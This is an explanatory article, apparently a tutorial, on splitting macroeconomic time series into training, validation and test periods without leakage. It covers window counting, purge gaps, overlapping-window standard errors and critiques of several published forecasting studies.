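# Splitting macroeconomic time series into training, validation and test periods without leakage

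## What it means to split one time series

A time series is a list of measurements of the same quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's gross domestic product (GDP) each quarter or its unemployment rate each month. A forecasting model estimates a later value of the series from its past values, sometimes along with other series. Economists cannot directly measure how accurate a model will be on future dates, so they hold back part of the history, fit the model on the rest and compare its forecasts with what happened. Splitting a series means choosing which dates to use for fitting the model and which to hold back for testing it.

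Ten invented quarterly unemployment rates are enough to show the parts:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (%) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

### Why three periods

A model's parameters are numbers, such as regression coefficients, that a fitting procedure computes from data. Its hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before fitting, such as how many past quarters the model receives or how strongly a penalty keeps the coefficients close to zero.

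The forecaster estimates the parameters on the training period. To choose the hyperparameters, they fit one model for each candidate setting and keep the setting with the smallest forecast error in the validation period, which comes next. The test period comes last, and they use it once, to measure the accuracy of the finished model. In the series above, quarters 1 to 6 could be the training period, 7 and 8 the validation period, and 9 and 10 the test period. The split dates would then be the ends of quarters 6 and 8.

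A separate test period is needed because the winning validation error is usually lower than the error on future data. Suppose twenty settings all have a true average error of 0.50 percentage points, and a short validation period measures each of them with independent random noise of standard deviation 0.05. The lowest of the twenty scores will be about 0.41 on average. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, call this a look-ahead bias because the forecaster chose the settings after seeing the validation outcomes, so the forecasts for those dates are no longer genuine. The test error becomes biased in the same way if the forecaster checks it, changes the model and checks again.

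### Origin, horizon and window

The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use. The target is the value to be forecast, and the horizon, *h*, is the number of steps from the origin to the target. If the origin is quarter 6, the target is quarter 7's value (6.1 percent) at a horizon of one and quarter 8's value (6.0 percent) at a horizon of two.

Many models learn from short examples, so the forecaster cuts the series into windows. A window is a run of consecutive inputs followed by its target, and the number of inputs is the context length, *L*. With *L* = 3 and *h* = 1, the first window has the inputs 4.0, 4.2 and 4.5 and the target 4.9. The second has the inputs 4.2, 4.5 and 4.9 and the target 5.4. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) arranges such windows as the rows of a matrix, each row one step later than the row above.

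That step is called the stride. A stride of one yields seven windows from the ten quarters, and a stride of two yields four, starting in quarters 1, 3, 5 and 7. At stride one, neighbouring windows share two of their three inputs, and the target of each window is an input of the next, so the seven windows contain much less information than seven unrelated examples would.

### Why a random split fails

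Unemployment this quarter is close to unemployment last quarter and next quarter, so holding out quarters at random leaves their neighbours in the training data. Random splits are standard in many machine-learning tasks, and they are sound when the examples are unrelated, as with a set of unrelated photographs.

Suppose the draw puts quarters 3, 6 and 9 in the test set and the other seven in the training set. The model is a lookup table with no economics in it. It stores the seven training values and estimates any missing quarter as the average of the nearest training value on each side. Its estimates are 4.55, 5.75 and 5.65, against true values of 4.5, 5.8 and 5.7, so the average absolute error is 0.05 points.

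A chronological split trains on quarters 1 to 7 and tests on quarters 8 to 10. The test quarters have no later training value to average with, so the table returns 6.1 for all three. The errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, an average of 0.43. This is higher than the random-split error partly because quarter 10 is three quarters past the last training value. But even if the forecaster adds each new figure as it arrives and forecasts only one quarter ahead, the average error is 0.27, more than five times the random-split figure.

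The results differed because the table's estimate for quarter 6 used the value from quarter 7, which a forecaster in quarter 5 could not have had. Random splitting turns forecasting into filling gaps, which is one of the standard criticisms that Hewamalage and colleagues list. In this series, it also hides the kind of difficulty a real forecaster faces. Under the ordered split, all seven training values come from a period of rising unemployment, and the fall comes only in the test period.

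How much a random split inflates a model's score depends on the model and the data. Inria's teaching page *Non i.i.d. data* uses a decision tree to predict Chevron's share price from those of other energy companies. Its *R²* (1 is perfect, 0 no better than always guessing the average) is 0.83 after shuffling and −2.18 when the test dates follow the training dates. In the Stanford MSE 125 course chapter *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a linear regression for Los Angeles air quality scores 0.66 on a random split and 0.69 on a chronological one. Much of the contrast is probably due to the decision tree's ability to memorise individual training points, which a regression with four inputs cannot do. The Stanford chapter still rejects the random split because it does not match how anyone would use the model.

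The one exception is that random splits can be valid for models that forecast a series purely from its own recent values, provided no correlation remains in the errors. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for that correlation first. The documentation for *sklearn.model_selection.TimeSeriesSplit*, a tool for splitting time series in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, is stricter. It calls shuffling inappropriate and requires every test observation to come after the training data. Forecasters have to select this tool themselves, because the library's general-purpose splitting function shuffles by default.

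Keeping the data in time order is not enough if the test period is very short. *Time Series Cross-Validation*, part of the documentation for the Python package tscv, gives a toy series in which the rule "*y* equals one minus *x*" fits the first four points and then the fifth, held out as a test. The true rule is that *y* equals the previous value of *x*. The false rule fails at three of the next four points, so a longer test period would have exposed it.

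### Moving the origin, and the two meanings of "rolling window"

A single forecast origin gives only one forecast per horizon, and one unusual quarter can make a poor model look good. Forecasters therefore test a model from many past origins, using only observations up to that date at each one. This is called pseudo-out-of-sample forecasting. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) illustrates it with a series of 25 observations, forecasting one to three steps ahead from each of eight origins, the 15th observation to the 22nd. This gives 24 forecasts instead of the three from a single origin, though many of them are for the same dates.

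At each origin the forecaster has to decide which past data to fit the model on. There are three common choices.

With a fixed estimation sample, the forecaster fits the parameters once, for example on quarters 1 to 6, and applies them at every later forecast origin. New figures may still enter as inputs.

An expanding estimation sample starts at a fixed date and grows with each forecast origin. For example, it covers quarters 1 to 6 at the first origin, 1 to 7 at the second and 1 to 8 at the third. The *Windows* documentation for the Python package macroforecast describes this as the standard pseudo-out-of-sample convention. An expanding sample discards no observations, which matters in a short series.

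A rolling estimation sample keeps the same length as it moves forward, covering quarters 1 to 6, then 2 to 7, then 3 to 8. Dropping the oldest data helps if the economy has changed since, but the smaller sample makes the parameter estimates noisier.

With an expanding or rolling sample, a forecaster can refit the parameters at every forecast origin without choosing the hyperparameters again. macroforecast has separate controls for the two, and Chi and colleagues hold the hyperparameters fixed throughout the test period while they keep updating the parameters.

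Writers use "rolling window" both for the model's input window as it slides along the series and for the rolling estimation sample. "A rolling window of 60 months" can therefore mean that the model takes 60 months as input for each forecast or that the forecaster fitted its parameters on 60 months of data, and the reader should check which is meant. A forecaster can use both at once. For example, a rolling estimation sample of six quarters, cut with *L* = 3 and *h* = 1, contains three windows. When the origin advances by a quarter, the sample loses its oldest window and gains a new one. In what follows, "window" means only the input-output example.

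### What makes macroeconomic series hard

Macroeconomic series are short. The dataset that Chi and colleagues use runs from February 1960 to January 2024, which is 768 months, or only 256 quarters of GDP. The forecaster has to fit the training, validation and test periods into that span.

They are also persistent, so each new value adds little information. If nine-tenths of a quarter's distance from the long-run average carries over into the next quarter, 256 quarters give about as precise an estimate of that average as 13 independent values would (256 × 0.1 / 1.9). Persistence also makes the simplest forecast, "no change", hard to beat. It is the best possible forecast for a random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise. When a good model's true advantage over "no change" is small, even a slight leak of future information can inflate its measured accuracy by as much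 as that advantage.

Recessions are rare. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates American business cycles, lists nine since 1960 in *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, totaling 95 months. From 1945 to 2020, the average contraction lasted 10.3 months and the average expansion 64.2. A test period from 2010 to 2019 would contain no recession, so a model could pass without being tested on the event its users most want warning of.

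The economy also changes over time. Central banks change how they set policy. For example, the Federal Reserve announced an explicit 2 percent inflation target only in January 2012. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that US inflation became substantially harder to forecast after the mid-1980s. Some shocks have no precedent in the data, and *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

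Finally, statistical offices revise published figures. The first official figure for US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4 percent, and the next two were −1.5 and −1.6 percent, as Agyekum and Obese report.

### A working test for leakage

Leakage occurs when information unavailable at the forecast origin affects the model or its inputs by any route. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it more generally as information about the target that should not legitimately be available. In forecasting, leakage can usually be identified by asking whether the forecaster could have known the information at the origin.

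The date that matters for each figure is its publication date. The unemployment figure for March, for example, isn't available until April. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026), a study of electricity markets, states the condition formally. A forecast may use only information available at or before *g* − Δ, where *g* is the deadline for the decision and Δ is the time needed to act on the information. Someone forecasting live cannot break this rule, but, as Alfalah points out, researchers can when they reconstruct the past from a complete archive.

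An input that marks each month as "recession" or "expansion" can leak future information, even though the NBER's dates are public. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the dating committee waits until it is confident before announcing a date, which often takes many months. It announced the December 2007 peak only in December 2008, so a replayed forecast for mid-2008 that uses the marker relies on information that was not available at the time.

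Future information gets in by five main routes:

- **Targets.** If the forecaster cuts the windows before splitting the series, later values can end up in training windows, a common fault according to *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). Longer horizons add a subtler version. With *h* = 2, the window whose inputs are quarters 3 to 5 has quarter 7 as its target, so a forecaster standing in quarter 6 could not have trained on it. Dropping such windows leaves a purge gap, the kind of extra separation between periods that *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on leakage-detection software, says some settings require.
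- **Settings.** Choosing hyperparameters by their test-period error makes the test a second validation period.
- **Preprocessing.** Forecasters often subtract a series' average before fitting. The average of all ten quarters above is 5.19, while that of the six training quarters is 4.80. Using 5.19 builds into the training data the fact that unemployment will be higher later. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list preprocessing on training and test data together as one of eight types of leakage.
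- **Revisions.** Today's figure for an old quarter may differ from the one in that date's vintage, meaning the dataset exactly as it stood then.
- **Pretraining.** Some forecasters now start from a large model that somebody else has already trained on many series, and those series may run through the test period. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes a model whose makers designed its training to exclude anything a forecaster could not have had in real time.

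Asking the question will not reveal that a test period is unlike the future. Kapoor and Narayanan count some mismatches of that kind as leakage too, but they need a different remedy. A forecaster who tests on 2010 to 2019 may have used no improper information, but those years contain no recession, and cleaning the data further will not change that.

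## A 70/15/15 split and its windows, counted out

Forecasters usually set the lengths of the three periods by percentage. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) report in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* that machine-learning researchers split their standard benchmark series 70/10/20 or 60/20/20. Those series have 7,588 to 69,680 time steps, so a few windows more or less at a boundary make no difference. In a short economic series, those few windows can make up most of a period.

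Anand, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *SciML in the Wild*, use a 70/15/15 split on yearly data for 23 countries. They forecast each country's GDP in dollars, real GDP growth, inflation, government debt and external debt one year ahead. The data start in 1960 for some countries and in 1990 for others, and all end in 2024.

For a country with *N* = 35 years, 70 percent is 24.5 and 15 percent is 5.25. Anand and colleagues round both down and give the remainder to the test period:

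| Period | Years | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1990–2013 | 24 |
| Validation | 2014–2018 | 5 |
| Test | 2019–2024 | 6 |

The models that learn from windows take five years of inputs (*L* = 5) and forecast the sixth, so each window needs six consecutive years. The validation period has only five years, so no window fits inside it. The test period has room for exactly one window, with inputs from 2019 to 2023 and 2024 as its target.

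The solution is to let a window's inputs include years from the preceding period. The first validation window takes 2009 to 2013 as inputs and 2014 as its target. Anand and colleagues start their test windows the same way, using the last five validation years, 2014 to 2018, to predict 2019. Every validation and test year then has its own forecast. These 11 windows and the 19 inside the training period add up to 30, the most that can be formed from 35 years.

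A validation window can take its inputs from the training period because the forecaster already knows them. At the end of 2013, anyone could look up the figures for 2009 to 2013, but not the figure for 2014. It does not matter that those five years were also used to fit the model. Only the targets have to fall within the validation period. If the inputs had to as well, a forecaster in early 2014 would have to ignore all earlier data and wait five years before making a first forecast.

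### Counting windows in a quarterly series

With a one-year horizon, the boundaries cause little further trouble, but longer horizons are harder to handle. The example here is a quarterly series, such as GDP growth, that runs from 1960Q1 to 2024Q4, so *N* = 260. Each window has eight quarters of inputs (*L* = 8), its target is the whole path of the next four quarters (*h* = 4), and the stride is one.

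A window occupies *L* + *h* = 12 quarters. The first starts in quarter 1, and the last has to start in quarter 249 to finish in quarter 260. The number of windows is therefore

*N* − *L* − *h* + 1 = 260 − 8 − 4 + 1 = 249.

With a stride of *s*, the number of windows is (*N* − *L* − *h*)/*s*, rounded down, plus one. Ait Yahia and colleagues point out that neighbouring windows at stride one share *L* + *h* − 1 time steps, which here means 11 of the 12 quarters in each window.

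A 70/15/15 split gives 182 quarters for training, 39 for validation and 39 for testing. Training runs from 1960Q1 to 2005Q2, validation from 2005Q3 to 2015Q1 and testing from 2015Q2 to 2024Q4.

### Where the periods meet

It is easy to apply the percentages to the wrong thing. Forecasting code often builds all the windows first and then cuts the list of windows, instead of the series, into 70, 15 and 15 percent. With 249 windows, that puts 174 in training, 37 in validation and 38 in the test. These are the windows around the first cut:

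| Window | Inputs | Targets | Place in the list split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 2002Q3–2004Q2 | 2004Q3–2005Q2 | Training |
| 172 | 2002Q4–2004Q3 | 2004Q4–2005Q3 | Training |
| 173 | 2003Q1–2004Q4 | 2005Q1–2005Q4 | Training |
| 174 | 2003Q2–2005Q1 | 2005Q2–2006Q1 | Training |
| 175 | 2003Q3–2005Q2 | 2005Q3–2006Q2 | Validation |

Windows 174 and 175 both have 2005Q3, 2005Q4 and 2006Q1 among their targets, so the model is trained on the correct answers for three quarters that it then forecasts in validation. At stride one, the number of shared quarters is always *h* − 1. The second cut has the same problem. 2014Q4, 2015Q1 and 2015Q2 are targets in both validation and test, so the forecaster chooses the settings partly by their performance on test data. How much this overstates a model's accuracy has to be measured by experiment, and *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* did so for one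 type of neural network.

The remedy is to fix the periods by date and assign a window to a period only if all of its targets fall there. Window 171 is the last training window because its final target, 2005Q2, is the last quarter of the training period. Windows 172 to 174 have targets on both sides of the boundary, so the forecaster drops them, and window 175 becomes the first validation window. The dropped windows form the purge gap, which is *h* − 1 windows wide at stride one. The forecaster also drops windows 211 to 213, which have targets on both sides of the second boundary.

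| Rule | Training | Validation | Test | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the list of windows 70/15/15 | 174 | 37 | 38 | 0 |
| Assign by target dates, inputs may reach back | 171 | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| Keep inputs and targets inside the period | 171 | 28 | 28 | 22 |

The last row shows the number of windows if inputs may not reach back into an earlier period. A validation or test period of *n* quarters supplies *n* − *h* + 1 windows if inputs may reach back and *n* − *L* − *h* + 1 if they may not. With 39 quarters, that is 36 or 28. Under the ban, the first test forecast would be for 2017Q2 to 2018Q1, so the model would never forecast the first two years of the test period. The number of training windows is the same either way, since there is no data before the training period.

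*HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows the second rule for electricity prices and shop sales. It defines the validation and test periods by the dates of the targets and uses a training window only if the window's whole target lies inside the fitting period.

Some researchers leave a wider gap. In cross-validation, a test block can have training data on both sides, and Hewamalage and colleagues describe a method that discards enough observations around the block to make the training and test sets independent. A chronological test does not need independence, because last quarter's growth is available to someone forecasting the next quarter, and a good model should use the connection between them. The test requires only that no training target be later than the first evaluation origin.

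The three windows purged at the first boundary need not be lost permanently either. After choosing the settings, the forecaster may refit the model on everything up to 2015Q1 before the test begins. The model then trains on 171 + 3 + 36 = 210 windows.

These counts are worth comparing with what the code produces. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe a bug in some data-loading code that drops the last batch of test windows. If the 36 test windows were processed in batches of 32, the bug would drop the last four and remove all of 2024 from the test.

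### A single target, four quarters ahead

Many models forecast one value *h* steps ahead instead of the whole path, which makes the leak harder to see. In *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) set up their traffic forecasts this way, with a separate set of valid windows for each period and horizon.

The quarterly series still has 249 windows, but the only target in each is now the fourth quarter after its inputs. If the forecaster splits the list after window 174, the last training target is 2006Q1 and the first validation target is 2006Q2. No quarter is a target on both sides, so a check for shared targets passes.

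Window 175 has its origin in 2005Q2. Windows 172, 173 and 174 have targets in 2005Q3, 2005Q4 and 2006Q1, so a forecaster in 2005Q2 could not have trained on any of them.

Sorting the windows by target date does not solve the problem. Window 171, with its target in 2005Q2, would be the last in training, and window 172, with its target in 2005Q3, would be the first in validation. But window 172's origin is 2004Q3, so the training data would still run three quarters past it. The forecaster again has to drop three windows. The simplest way to do this is to end the training targets at 2005Q2, start validation with the forecast made in 2005Q2, and do the same at the second boundary. That leaves 171, 36 and 36 windows, as before.

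If the forecaster refits the model at each new origin, the same condition applies each time. A model that forecasts four quarters ahead from 2010Q4 can train only on windows whose inputs end by 2009Q4.

Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, use stretches of 400 days, with 14 days of inputs and horizons of up to 14 days. The window formula gives 400 − 14 − 14 + 1 = 373 forecast origins. They use the first 223 for training and the remaining 150 for evaluation, with no gap between them, so at the 14-day horizon the last 13 training targets are later than the first evaluation origin.

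This probably matters little for their main question, whether adding a second series improves a forecast, because the models they compare, with and without that series, train on the same 13 targets. It would matter more to someone who used either model's error to estimate how well it would do in practice.

### Thirty-six test windows, about nine separate outcomes

With the leak closed, the 39-quarter test period has 36 windows, but they overlap. In the original design, each window has a four-quarter target and shares three of those quarters with the next window's target. Only nine windows fit in the test period without sharing any target quarters, so it contains about nine separate four-quarter outcomes.

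The effect on standard errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the model forecasts total growth over the coming four quarters, and its error is the sum of four independent quarterly shocks of equal size. Errors from neighbouring origins have three shocks in common, so their correlation is 0.75. At two quarters apart it is 0.5, at three it is 0.25, and beyond that it is zero. If σ² is the variance of one error, the variance of the average of *n* errors is

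(σ²/*n*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*h*)], summed over *k* = 1 to *h* − 1.

For *n* = 36 and *h* = 4, the bracket equals 3.86. The 36 errors therefore measure the model's average error about as precisely as 36/3.86 = 9.3 independent errors would. The true standard error is almost twice the usual σ/√*n*. A forecaster who used the usual formula would find a "significant" bias in an unbiased model about 32 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

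Forecasters mostly compare models by their squared errors, which are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves. If the shocks are normally distributed, the correlations fall to 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06, and the 36 windows provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, rather than nine.

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, found the same pattern in real data, though the data came from wearable sensors used to identify people's activities. Their windows overlap by up to 75 percent, the same overlap as four-quarter targets at stride one. At 75 percent overlap, they had almost four times as many test windows as with no overlap, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information.

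Shi and colleagues also simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers. A test that treated the overlapping windows as independent gave a false positive in 16.9 percent of cases, and correcting for the dependence reduced that to 7.2 percent. They warn against simply dividing the number of windows by four, because the right adjustment depends on the data and the models' errors.

Economists usually make the correction with the Diebold–Mariano test. At each origin, the forecaster takes the difference between two models' squared errors. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. The standard error allows for correlation only between origins up to *h* − 1 steps apart, because the errors of an optimal *h*-step forecast are uncorrelated at longer distances.

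Agyekum and Obese use this test for US inflation, and *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses it for Canadian unemployment and inflation. Both multiply the statistic by a correction for small samples:

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*].

With 36 windows and a four-quarter horizon, the factor is 0.90. It reduces a statistic of 2.1 to 1.9, below the 2.03 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

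Even that may be too lenient. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, explain that the standard test can find far too many differences in small samples, and that its variance estimate can be negative. They recommend other variance estimates, with critical values that account for the noise in those estimates. For 36 forecasts and a bandwidth of 3 (a setting for how far apart correlated errors may be), one of their formulas raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.21.

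The difference changed some of their own results. They compared the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters with a "no change" forecast over the 44 quarters from 2006 to 2016. The survey showed some advantages under the standard test that the stricter one did not confirm. Samples of this size are not unusual in economics. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) evaluates between 36 and 42 forecasts at each horizon.

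### What a larger stride changes

Spacing the windows further apart is one way to avoid overlapping targets. At a stride of four, the test period supplies nine windows with no target quarter in common, which makes ordinary standard errors easier to defend. It also becomes safe to cut the list of windows, because the number of target quarters shared across the cut, *h* minus the stride, is now zero.

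A stride of four does not make the test more informative, however, because the 36 overlapping windows already included those nine and, for squared errors, held about as much information as 13 independent ones. The result also depends on where the forecaster starts. From a first origin of 2015Q1, a stride of four tests only forecasts made in the first quarter of a year. Neighbouring windows still share four input quarters, and the targets of one window are inputs of the next. If the model misses something that lasts for several years, its errors will remain correlated.

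A larger stride can do real harm in training. A stride of four would leave 43 of the 171 training windows. *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices* (2026), a paper on disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, reports a simulation of how overlap between training windows affects test error. Raising the overlap from zero to 80 percent, with the same underlying data, cut the error by 26.8 percent, from 0.7228 to 0.5293. The test scored every point once, so the improvement did not come from counting test data repeatedly. The simulated series had 90,000 points, and the gain could be quite different with 182 quarters.

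The forecaster can choose the training and test strides separately, and so can simplify the test without thinning out the training windows. The test stride can also differ from the horizon. Zhang and colleagues forecast electricity prices 24 hours ahead, once every 24 hours, so those targets do not overlap. For one set of shops, they forecast 48 days ahead, once a week. That gives 46 test origins in 363 days, a period that holds only seven non-overlapping 48-day outcomes. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample whole blocks of time instead of individual windows.

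### What six test years can show

Anand and colleagues took three precautions against leakage. They fitted the scaler, which converts each series to a common range, only on the training years. They built the validation and test windows so that no future target appeared among the inputs. They fixed the models' settings before the test and used the validation years only to choose between models and decide when to stop training. At a horizon of one year, the purge gap is *h* − 1 = 0, so they had no windows to drop. The design is sound, apart from the issue of later revisions to the published figures.

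The paper compares five models. ARIMA is a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own recent changes and forecast errors. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences. A neural ODE is a network that learns how fast the five economic variables change. The other two, a physics-informed neural network (PINN) and a universal differential equation (UDE), also include assumed relationships, such as a tendency for growth to return to its average.

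The accuracy measure was *R²*, averaged over the five variables. Only eight of the 115 results (23 countries times five models) were above zero, six of them from ARIMA and two from the neural ODE. The best was 0.23, for ARIMA in Turkey, and the worst was below −11,000, for the UDE in Peru. ARIMA came first in 22 countries. The neural ODE beat the PINN in 17 countries and the UDE in 18. Anand and colleagues conclude that assumed relationships can reduce accuracy when they do not match the economy.

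A negative *R²* means the model's squared errors are larger in total than those of a constant forecast equal to the mean. Anand and colleagues interpret this as a failure to beat even a simple guess, but their formula does not specify the period over which they take the mean. If it is the test period, the constant forecast uses information that no forecaster had.

The choice of mean can change *R²* substantially, as the invented unemployment series shows. Its last three values are 6.0, 5.7 and 5.3, and the value before them is 6.1. Forecasting "no change" each quarter gives 6.1, 6.0 and 5.7. These forecasts have an *R²* of −0.05 when measured against the mean of the three test quarters, 5.67, and 0.84 when measured against the mean of the seven training quarters, 4.99.

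Agyekum and Obese avoid the problem by measuring *R²* against the "no change" forecast, which is available at every forecast origin. For the 23 countries, a mean taken from the test years would make the models look worse than they were, so the negative scores do not prove that the models would have lost to a guess available at the time. The ranking of models on any single variable would not change, because every model faces the same benchmark. The ranking on the five-variable average is less reliable, because a variable that hardly moves during the test years can produce a very large negative *R²* that outweighs the other four.

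Six test years are also very few. Even if the six errors were independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the measured mean squared error would be 58 percent of the true mean squared error (√(2/6)). The countries with data going back to 1960 have 11 test years, which lowers the figure only to 43 percent.

The margins that Anand and colleagues report do not measure how much a score would change with different test years. For India, they give the neural ODE's score as 0.052 ± 0.008, where the margin is the spread over five runs with different random starting values, all forecasting the same test years. Having 23 countries reduces this uncertainty less than 23 independent series would, because events such as the 2020 pandemic hit most of them at once.

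As a further check, Anand and colleagues repeated the exercise with 65/15/20 and 80/10/10 splits and found much the same ranking. They take this as evidence that the result does not depend on where the boundary lies. With 35 years of data and the same rounding, these are the periods:

| Split | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65/15/20 | 1990–2011 (22) | 2012–2016 (5) | 2017–2024 (8) |
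| 70/15/15 | 1990–2013 (24) | 2014–2018 (5) | 2019–2024 (6) |
| 80/10/10 | 1990–2017 (28) | 2018–2020 (3) | 2021–2024 (4) |

The check shows that the ranking stays the same when the amount of training data changes. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in other years, because all three test periods end in 2024 and include 2021 to 2024.

ARIMA may also have led because it was fitted to more data, and more recent data, than its rivals. Anand and colleagues fitted it on the training and validation years together, 29 in all, while the neural networks were trained on 24 and used the other five only for stopping and selection. This is not leakage, since all 29 years come before the test. Anand and colleagues suggest that ARIMA gained from starting each forecast at the latest observed value, but the neural ODE and the UDE did so too. A fairer comparison would refit the neural networks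 on all 29 years after choosing when to stop. The difference in training data does not affect the ranking of the neural ODE above the PINN and the UDE, which Anand and colleagues consider the more informative result.

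## Windows built before the split: what experiments measured

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed measured how much building windows before the split improves a model's score. They trained an LSTM to forecast daily mean temperature from 1,462 days of records, from January 2013 to April 2017. In the "leaky" runs, they cut windows from the whole series and then divided the windows. In the "clean" runs, they divided the days first and then cut windows separately inside each part.

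The experiments compared three ways of dividing the data. The two-way split trains on the first 80 percent and tests on the rest. The three-way split uses the first 70 percent for training, the next 10 percent for validation and the last 20 percent for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation cuts the data into ten consecutive blocks, or folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine.

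Their measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), here in degrees, and they express the effect of the leak as

RMSE Gain = (RMSE of clean runs − RMSE of leaky runs) / RMSE of clean runs × 100.

A gain of 10 percent means the error looked a tenth smaller in the leaky runs. Albelali and Ahmed ran each setup ten times and averaged the results. They call the horizon the "lag step".

| Days of input | Horizon (days) | Two-way gain (%) | Three-way gain (%) | Ten-fold gain (%) |
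|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.93 | 3.68 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46 | 1.64 | 19.29 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56 | 4.97 | 20.51 |

With ten folds, the error fell from 2.0868 to 1.6841 two days ahead and from 2.8925 to 2.2987 three days ahead. With the two sequential splits, the reduction stayed below 5 percent throughout. Albelali and Ahmed also conclude that short inputs make leakage worse, but the ten-fold results don't show a steady pattern. The reduction one day ahead was largest with seven days of input, not three.

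### One boundary against eighteen edges

The small effect in the two-way split is to be expected. By the *h* − 1 rule, the leak affects no training windows at a horizon of one day and only two of the 1,160 at three days, which can hardly change what an LSTM learns.

The gains in the sequential splits are therefore probably noise, or the result of testing on slightly different days. The largest gain, 4.97 percent, comes from a difference of 0.13 degrees between averages. This difference is smaller than its standard error because the clean runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.51).

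Ten folds have nine internal boundaries, and the folds on both sides of each boundary take a turn as the test fold, which makes 18 edges. The training data come before the test fold at half of these edges, as in a sequential split, and after it at the other half. When they come after it, the training windows nearest the edge include the test fold's outcomes among their inputs. The nearest window shares nine of its ten inputs with the last test window, and its target is the temperature one day after the one the model must forecast. Temperatures on neighbouring days are similar, so this target helps the model make that forecast.

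At a horizon of three days, 12 test windows at each edge overlap in time with a training window, for a total of 216 of the 1,450 test windows, or 15 percent. If the leak let the model forecast all 216 perfectly and left the other errors unchanged, the RMSE would fall by about 8 percent, assuming the errors were otherwise evenly spread. The measured fall was 20.5 percent, so the overlap at the edges cannot explain all of it.

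### What else differed between the runs

Part of the result at two days may come from a single bad run. Albelali and Ahmed did not fix the random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights. The ten clean runs at that horizon have a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.07 or less for the other clean ten-fold setups. Nine runs with an error of 1.94 and one with 3.43 would produce the reported average and standard deviation, and the gain in a typical run would then be 13 percent. At three days, the difference is about six times its standard error, so random variation does not explain it.

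Another possibility is that some of the leaky runs shuffled the windows. Their ten-fold cross-validation error was 1.86 at one day and 1.68 at two, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. An earlier set of runs also built the windows first and forecast one day ahead. Its ten-fold error was 1.85 to 1.86 without shuffling, and 1.64 to 1.68 with shuffling and at least 50 passes through the training data. The two-day error looks like the shuffled results. Albelali and Ahmed specify unshuffled folds in their design, but their discussion of the findings warns about shuffled ones.

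Those earlier runs also show the effect of shuffling fairly directly. With 50 passes through the data, the ten-fold cross-validation error was 1.85 with the windows in time order and 1.67 after shuffling, almost 10 percent lower. Both versions test every window once, so the difference doesn't come from an easier set of test days.

The clean runs have problems of their own:

- They do not let inputs reach back across a boundary, so they lose the first forecasts in every fold. At a horizon of two days they make 1,352 test forecasts, against 1,451 in the leaky runs. A better control would drop only the windows that break the *h* − 1 rule and keep the test days the same.
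- They may contain false jumps. When the test fold is in the middle, the training data are two separate stretches of time. If the code joins them before cutting windows, a few windows will have inputs from before the gap and a target about five months later. Albelali and Ahmed do not report how they handled this.
- They still train on the future. The model that forecasts the third fold has learned from the fourth to the tenth, which is defensible only for certain kinds of model. Neither version measures how well someone could have forecast the third fold at the time.

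The experiment supports using a date-based split, especially with cross-validation, but its 20 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for GDP or inflation. Temperature has a strong yearly cycle that the model can learn from the other folds, and the economy has nothing as regular. Macroeconomic series are also much shorter, which makes the overlap worse. In the 260-quarter example, with eight quarters of input and a four-quarter target, ten folds would leave 198 of the 249 windows (80 percent) sharing at least one quarter with a training window, compared with 15 percent for the temperature data.

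### How benchmark code draws the borders

Researchers who compare deep-learning forecasters usually reuse an existing data loader, the code that cuts a series into windows, so one programmer's choice can affect many papers. A common test case is a set of daily exchange rates for eight currencies, which the Python library torch_timeseries lists with 7,588 rows from 1990 to 2016. The usual 70/10/20 split gives 5,311 days for training, 760 for validation and 1,517 for testing if the training and test lengths are rounded down.

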